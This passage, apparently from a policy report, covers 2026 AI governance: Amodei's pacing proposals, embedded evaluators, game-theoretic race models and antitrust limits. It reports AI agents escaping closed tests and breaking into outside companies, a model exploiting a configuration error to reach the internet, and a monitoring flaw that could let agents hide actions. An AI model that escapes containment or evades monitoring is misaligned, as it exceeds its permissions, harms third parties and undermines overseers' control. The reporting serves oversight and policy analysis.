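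A small company that adapts an open model may also be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer, because the definition counts both the original training and later modifications. If it has, it would have only the basic duties while its revenue stayed below $500 million. This limits the burden, but clearer wording would remove the doubt.

### A power to block a release

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic had supported all three state laws because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have required useless work while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better rules. He thought that evidence had now arrived, particularly with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed that AI could threaten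 banks, infrastructure and national security.

Amodei proposed regulating AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A government agency, or private organisations it authorised and inspected, would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release.

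This would change a developer's incentives far more than the state fines do. A one-month block on a model that would have brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would cost the company about $570 million in sales, 190 times the largest state fine. Regulators would also not have to find out after a release that a company had skipped the tests, because it could not legally release the model without doing them. Han and colleagues noted the same advantage in vaccine approval. The EU already has a milder version of this power, since the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

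Regulators need reliable tests to decide which releases to block, but Anthropic's experience with biology shows that test results can be ambiguous. Regulators who block every doubtful model may hold back useful ones, while requiring clear proof of danger may let a dangerous one through. A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes or to help that company's rivals. Amodei wants to limit the power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

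Amodei also warns in his essay that drug approval, which typically takes seven or eight years, could delay treatments that AI discovers. Opponents could use this argument against him, because an AI regulator could become just as slow. He answers that AI itself presents new dangers that can emerge very quickly, whereas he worries more about excessive delay for the products it helps to create.

The proposal would do less about a race inside the companies using unreleased models. The power to block applies only to deployment, so a lab's researchers could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The state laws already require large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but they do not let the states stop that use. Amodei thinks stronger measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft,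 but he does not think governments should adopt them yet.

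## July to September 2026: AI companies call for a slower pace

Campaigners and academics had wanted a limit on the pace of AI development since 2023. In the summer of 2026, founders and chief scientists of the leading companies began to ask for a way to set one.

### What changed minds

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had left a closed test without permission and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other developers, including Anthropic. Altman called the July incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios, and told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

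Anthropic had already announced in April that Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June it reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

The June disclosure was a sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. This makes a race more dangerous, because researchers have less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. But it also makes a lead more valuable, because a company that is slightly ahead can use its better model to get further ahead. In the two-lab game, a lab prefers to slow alongside its rival once the chance of disaster exceeds 20 per cent. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 5, that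 threshold would rise to 50 per cent, so developers could become much more afraid and still keep racing.

### The employees' statement

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure. Its signatories warn that AI research may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a particular pace.

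They explain that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The signatories include research leaders at competing companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Amodei, several of his co-founders, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. One version of the statement's page lists 1,171 names. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement had 1,224 signatories the day after its release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

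John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In an assurance game, a lab can expect the others to slow only if it knows that they are afraid too, and that they know it is afraid. A public list of names from rival companies helps with this. However, signing is easy, as it was at Asilomar in 2017, and most employees cannot decide how fast their company moves. The requested new tools could do more, because labs could use them to check on each other.

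### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, shortly after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. The essay gives only the month, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* dates the essay's main commitment to 12 September, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* dates Altman's reply to the same day.

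Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the July incident showed him what a group of agents could do without being asked. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

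He also thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

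By this argument, extra time is more valuable in 2026 than it was in 2023, but waiting also costs companies more. In 2023 the leading companies had much less revenue to lose, and Anthropic had not yet committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies stop training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

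**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines both the finished models and how they are trained. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff in a similar way.

Amodei proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Because legislation is slow, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

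**Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would be to test models before release, and harder still would be to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that a country loses little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left both sides able to deter an attack.

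The first step makes the others easier to check. Suppose lab A will slow down only if it is at least 58 per cent sure that lab B will too, and it currently puts the chance at 50 per cent. Suppose also that evaluators inside B would report a slowdown 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. If they report one, A should be 82 per cent sure that B has slowed. But evaluators can only confirm a slowdown that a company has promised or begun.

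Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. Altman called it a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, adding that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top, since a rival matched a demanding promise the same day. Musk and Hassabis also backed the call for pacing, but Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would not slow the race to develop them inside the companies.

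### What the evaluators can see and say

The details took longer to settle than the promises. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic then became more open in its talks with evaluators. These are the arrangements the two companies had announced by December 2026:

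| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | Agreements signed 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; SecureBio and Faculty with more limited access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | For METR, about the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | What each assessment needs, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models |
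| Publication | No veto over METR's findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | For Apollo, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but said the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee tells them that something went wrong, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

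ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded evaluators to follow. The agreements came in the same week that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. OpenAI therefore had legal reasons to let evaluators in, in addition to its promise.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what Amodei proposed, though Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered full employee-like access. Both also choose their own evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He said large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure,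 whereas six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

Even a small review can find weaknesses, however. In a pilot earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

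### When companies slowed down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work in 2026 without an agreement that rivals would do the same:

- Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably cost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted by Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
- OpenAI paused model training after the July incident, which Altman said had forced it to do so.
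- OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and internal use of its frontier models. It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.
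- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the first major stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. It also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse.

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI also barred its research systems from the internet.

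There is little sign that rivals joined these pauses. Two days after OpenAI's September pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a site that republishes commentary. But a company can release a model it finished training months earlier, so these launches do not show how fast either company was training its next one.

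A selfish company might have made the same choices. OpenAI was notifying outside organisations, more than 100 by October, about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another escape would have added to its legal and commercial problems. Its September pause shows that a developer will stop when the danger falls on itself, as the two-lab game would predict, but not that OpenAI would stop to protect the public at its own expense.

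Anthropic also had a commercial reason for its delay. It wanted stronger protection for its model weights, and a thief who copied them could give a competitor the model for almost nothing. But the company also gave something up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart; if the gap is three months, the delay equals half of it.

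The Mythos delay lasted longest and may have required the developer to give up the most, so it is the best evidence that a developer will sacrifice part of its lead on its own. But the estimate of how much Anthropic gave up comes from Anthropic itself. Anthropic also made its choices under government pressure, because the model's abilities had led the Trump administration to act as what Axios called an "industry gatekeeper".

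### A speed limit in days

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he proposed principles for a law that would govern its speed.

The law would cover companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to host evaluators and accept outside tests and audits. The authorities could stop training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. This goes further than Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block only releases.

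The law would also make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before developers used it to build another. Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research. This wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

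Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, considers 14 days almost worthless. In September he compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he revised the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

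Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Over six generations, the waits of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's legal proposal would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day waits in Anthropic's voluntary version would add at most 84 days, less than a quarter of that time. Both estimates assume that developers make no other progress during the waits, but they could keep improving their methods with older models.

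### Doubts about motives, rules and rivals

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had already dismissed the first essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, points out that Anthropic's prospectus listed the training delay as a risk to investors in October, and that the company then presented it as safety leadership. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought.

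A company can benefit from appearing careful and also mean it. Restraint can also delay a share sale. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, though it may have had other reasons to wait. Tech Trenches raises a better objection by asking how outsiders could know that Anthropic's delay happened, since nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. The newsletter accepts that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic could provide a more direct check if they can see the training schedule and publish what they find.

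Some smaller developers worry more about regulation than about the race. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had thought a lot about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also warned that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies "close the club behind them". A law limited to frontier AI would spare most start-ups, but a slower pace would help the current leaders keep their position.

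President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That criticism had some basis, because Amodei had called for cooperation while also calling for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to be kept from China. Those restrictions give China less reason to believe that a joint speed limit would serve both countries.

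## September 2026: a model of when profit-seeking firms would slow down

Without a government limit, companies will slow down only if they have their own reasons to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each stop permanently.

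On 24 September, 12 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Fudenberg and Koh released a fuller model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can slow down, pause and speed up again whenever they like. The economists work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down or pause without a government forcing them to.

### How the model works

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle. It grows at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change. If *g* is 0.5, safety improves half as fast as the AI of a racing firm.

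There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the safe level. Once the leading firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently. The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so a firm that is behind can race to catch up without adding any. If the leader pauses above the safe level, the danger continues until the safe level catches up, because the AI it has already built is still there. Two firms with equal capability can avoid all danger by pacing, which here means moving along the safe level at speed *g*.

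A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a capability gain of 0.1 raises a firm's profit by about 22 per cent and cuts its rival's by nearly 10 per cent. If both firms gain 0.1, both profits rise by just over 10 per cent.

The danger may grow as the leader moves further above the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing danger with one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant rate of danger that would make a race starting at the safe level worth as much to the firms as it is under the changing danger. A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59 per cent chance of disaster over one unit of time.

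### Three levels of danger

If both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up 1 − *g* of progress per unit of time. Each firm loses α in profit growth for every unit of progress it gives up and gains β for every unit its rival gives up. The net cost to each is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5 when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. A firm that slows alone doesn't get the gain from its rival slowing, so it loses (1 − *g*)α, or 1 with the same values.

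These two costs are the model's cutoffs. The table adds an example from each range, calculated with the paper's formulas and a discount rate of 3. The values are each firm's discounted future profits, expressed as multiples of its initial earnings per unit of time.

| Effective hazard | What is stable | Example hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
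| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Below 0.5, the firms have no collective action problem between themselves, because both earn more by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, they are in an assurance game, so each will slow down only if it trusts the other to do the same.

None of the three ranges is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. Whenever both firms would profit more from pacing together than from racing together, they can keep pacing, because each would see the other speed up and could respond immediately. In the two-lab game, each lab chose only once, so neither could respond.

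Above 1, a leader that has just reached the safe level would rather slow down for a while than race, even against a rival that never slows, so constant racing is not an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh write that "only pacing survives" in this range, but their theorem compares two particular strategies and does not exclude every mixture of racing and pausing.

In the model, a firm could also use its rival's self-interest by pausing and letting the rival take the lead. The rival's own capability then determines the danger, so the rival has a reason to slow down for its own sake, which protects both firms. The tactic depends on the rival seeing the pause. When progress is hidden in the model, two equally advanced firms can keep racing however great the hazard, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing alone.

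The cutoffs also depend on how profitable AI is. If α rises from 2 to 3, they become 1 and 1.5, and a hazard of 0.9 no longer supports pacing. If a technology becomes more profitable as it becomes more dangerous, firms may not become more careful.

### What a leader loses by slowing first

In the paper's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, one firm is at the safe level and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the rival will always race, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3448 if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows to the speed of safety until the rival catches up and then races. The leader prefers to race because slowing avoids danger for only a short time and loses its lead.

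By the paper's formula, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the rival would also slow down after catching up. The leader therefore needs to be only about 17 per cent sure that its rival will join it. This threshold is low because the leader can start racing again if the rival does not slow down, having lost only a small lead.

A larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait for its rival to catch up. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm more than about 0.29 ahead would race forever, even if its rival were certain to pace after catching up, because waiting would take too long and give up too much of its advantage. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a large lead made the leader more careful. Askell and her co-authors expected close races to be harder to de-escalate, but in this model two firms are most likely to slow down together when they are level.

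### How long a firm can hide its progress

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys a new model a fixed time *L* after building it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival, earns no profit, and creates no danger.

Suppose both firms pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other break the agreement. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for a time *L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but the cheater keeps the lead of (1 − *g*)*L* it has built. If the expected payoff from cheating, *B*(*L*), is greater than the payoff from pacing, *P*(0), the agreement fails.

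The longest delay that pacing can survive is the *L* at which the two payoffs are equal. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, *P*(0) is 0.4. For a constant hazard λ between 0.5 and 1, solving *B*(*L*) = *P*(0) gives

*L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The results below are arithmetic from this formula, not figures that Fudenberg and Koh report.

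| Hazard | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that raced secretly for 0.61 time units would build a lead of about 0.30. For as long as no disaster happened, its profits would then be about 36 per cent higher than if both firms had raced from the start. At a hazard of 0.6, the danger offsets much less of such a gain, so even a short period of secret racing makes cheating worthwhile.

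If the delay is longer than the limit, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Secrecy can therefore undo an agreement between two firms that fear the same disaster and would both benefit from slowing down.

The time unit is abstract, so 0.61 does not stand for a number of months. If a company discounts its profits by 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit would make one unit equal to 30 years, which is far too slow for AI. If one unit were a year, profits a year away would be worth only 5 per cent of profits today. The numbers are better for comparing levels of danger than for setting a deadline for inspectors.

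Firms could shorten the delay by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators. According to Fudenberg and Koh, this would let firms sustain pacing in more situations.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies from inside a closed test. If internal models are dangerous too, a firm that secretly races ahead risks its own profits before it has gained anything, which should make cheating less tempting. But it would also expose its rival and the public to a danger they did not know about.

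In this model, the limit on concealment never changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between two countries, is less optimistic. In that model, deterring a breach takes more monitoring over time, until the monitoring costs one country more than it gains from cooperating. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response to breaches can make an agreement last longer.

### Why information helps here but increased the risk in 2013

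In the 2013 model, races were safest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding progress makes restraint harder. The results differ mainly because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once. A team that learns its rival is close can use that information only to decide how much risk to take, because it cannot respond later to what the rival does. As *Racing to Ruin* points out, firms in such a model cannot observe each other and coordinate over time.

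When firms choose repeatedly, each can respond if it sees the other speed up, so a firm that knows its rival would notice has less to gain by doing so. In the 2013 model, two evenly matched teams dropped nearly all their precautions if they knew they were level, whereas two evenly matched firms in the 2026 model can keep to a slower pace because each can see whether the other is doing the same.

The two models also concern different information about rivals. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while firms that are pacing need to know whether their rivals have sped up. The leader may hurry if evaluators report that a rival is two weeks behind, but has a reason to keep to the agreed speed if they report that the rival is doing so. Evaluators could therefore confirm that a company is keeping an agreement without publishing exactly how close it is to the front.

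More information does not always help in a repeated race, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm cannot resume after stopping, and it does not know whether its rival is a type that never stops. If it would learn quickly that its rival had stopped, it can keep going and wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent both firms from stopping early, until detection is fast enough to make an early stop possible again. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" for this reason. A firm loses less by slowing down first if it can resume later, as in the September model.

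Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize and finds that they would slow to the pace best for all of them if each published every capability finding immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. Bostrom's worry that openness narrows the leader's margin still applies to partial openness, which brings rivals closer without ending the contest. Gan also notes that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign competitors can use what is published.

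### More than two firms

The September model has only two firms, while the real race has several. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that their reasoning about when firms stop extends to more firms if everyone immediately sees each one stop. But if the danger depends only on the leader, as in both of their models, one firm that keeps racing can undo the restraint of all the others.

Having more firms may also change how each one behaves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose more than they gain from building AGI.

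Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that an AI catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well take part and hope to win. A selfish company can therefore keep building AI while sincerely warning about it and asking for rules that bind everyone.

Gan's model also has labs racing harder as their number grows. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, with these results:

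| Number of labs | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |

The percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the value of arriving early so that three labs would choose 50 per cent.

Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors in an earlier model of dangerous competition. In that model, the danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Merging AI companies therefore might not make them safer, particularly if two rivals remained.

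The models also differ on what one company can achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm can sometimes benefit from convincingly committing to slow down, because competitors respond by slowing too. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its capability research to the jointly best level, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas a rule binding all three labs would reduce it to 6 per cent.

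In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and keeps it throughout, so labs cannot reward restraint or punish a breach. This makes voluntary cooperation look harder than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which may make it look too easy because each lab has only one rival to watch.

### When firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in the September model know how dangerous each level of capability is. Suppose instead that one believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The less worried firm expects to earn more by racing, whatever the other does. The more worried firm would like both to pace, but it does better by racing if the other always races, so the less worried firm's choice determines how fast both go.

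In Polborn's model, too, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. Developers differ widely enough for this to matter. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of catastrophe is 5 to 10 per cent, far below the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent for development at full speed. Companies with such different estimates might be playing different games.

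The model also assumes that firms know exactly where the safe level is. Real developers have had trouble judging even whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, so two companies could disagree about whether one of them was pacing or already racing. An agreement to limit speed would need a measure of progress that both sides accepted and a way to check for secret work.

Doubt about whether a rival will stop can do as much harm as disagreement about the danger. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, two firms that are both willing to stop will still race until disaster strikes if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

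### Safety that firms cannot speed up

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms have to give up less speed to stay safe. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45, previously too low to support permanent pacing, would then be high enough to rule out constant racing. Public funding for safety research could therefore slow a race without anyone imposing a speed limit on firms.

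In the model, however, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need stronger models to make progress on safety, slowing development would also slow safety. And if firms had to pay for safety research themselves, each could leave the other to pay for it, because both would benefit.

Gan's model gives another reason for caution. If a requirement raised the share of computing power that each lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the three labs would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also faced a common limit on capability research, it would fall to 4 per cent.

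Pacing also has to start before capability gets too far ahead of safety. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other and following Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy would pause only if they were within about 0.06 of the safe level. They could pass that point after racing for just 0.12 time units. After that, they would lose more by waiting for safety than they would gain, so they would race even under this strategy. Firms that postponed an agreement until the danger was obvious might therefore no longer want one.

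### When the firms' interests differ from the public's

In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so they may accept a great deal of danger. Both prefer to race at a hazard of 0.3, which is in the lowest range, even though it means a 26 per cent chance of disaster in the first unit of time and a 95 per cent chance within ten. If they race forever, a disaster will eventually happen. They accept this because near-term profits matter more to them than distant losses.

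At that hazard, the two firms together earn about 0.070 more by racing than by pacing. Suppose a disaster would also cost outsiders 0.8, the two firms' combined value if they paced. Discounted at the same rate, the expected loss to outsiders would be 0.073, slightly more than the firms' gain. The loss would be far larger if the disaster killed large numbers of people. This comparison leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress, but the two firms also ignore those gains except where they bring in profit.

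Cooperation between the firms may not protect the public either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if profits grow fast enough, two firms can both earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by both pacing. Each gains from the period when its rival waits, but the racing firm goes above the safe level, which exposes everyone to more danger than if both had paced.

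## Autumn 2026: whether competition law allows rivals to slow down together

Rivals that agree to slow down may be protecting the public or their own profits. Under American competition law, known as antitrust law, such agreements are suspect whatever the motive. In September 2026 Amodei therefore asked the US government to support common limits on AI development and to make it legal for companies to discuss them. Within a week, customers had sued four developers, alleging that they had already agreed to slow down.

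### When a slowdown is a restriction on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

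Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production. Limits on output usually concern quantity, as when the leading steelmakers all agree to make less steel and its price rises. But if labs agree to delay a better model by six months, their customers are left with a worse one in the meantime, even if no price changes.

In the two-lab game, each lab gets 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. Two steelmakers choosing between forming a cartel and competing could face the same payoffs, so the companies' own gains can't show whether an agreement protects the public or exploits customers.

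Labs would have a better chance under the rule of reason. An agreement can qualify if it is ancillary, meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* applies this doctrine to ventures between chemical companies. If two labs test a model together and agree not to release it until the tests end, the delay serves their joint project. But a court could treat a promise to train fewer models as a "naked" restraint, which is illegal per se, because its only purpose is to slow down.

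The Supreme Court has given little weight to safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already chosen competition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers who wanted higher fees for defending poor clients, despite their argument that better pay would mean better representation.

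Labs would therefore have to argue that their agreement helps competition. They could do this for common tests, which let customers compare models and choose the safer ones. A delay that mainly protects people who never buy AI is harder to defend this way, though these are the people Askell and colleagues expect companies to neglect. Neither court case involved a danger like the one Amodei describes, and a judge might hesitate to apply those rulings to it.

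A company that relied on such hesitation would take a large risk, because private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Suppose an agreed delay reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $5 a month each for six months. The losses would total $300 million and the tripled damages $900 million, which is 300 times the largest fine for a violation of New York's or Illinois's AI safety law.

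### The subscribers' lawsuit

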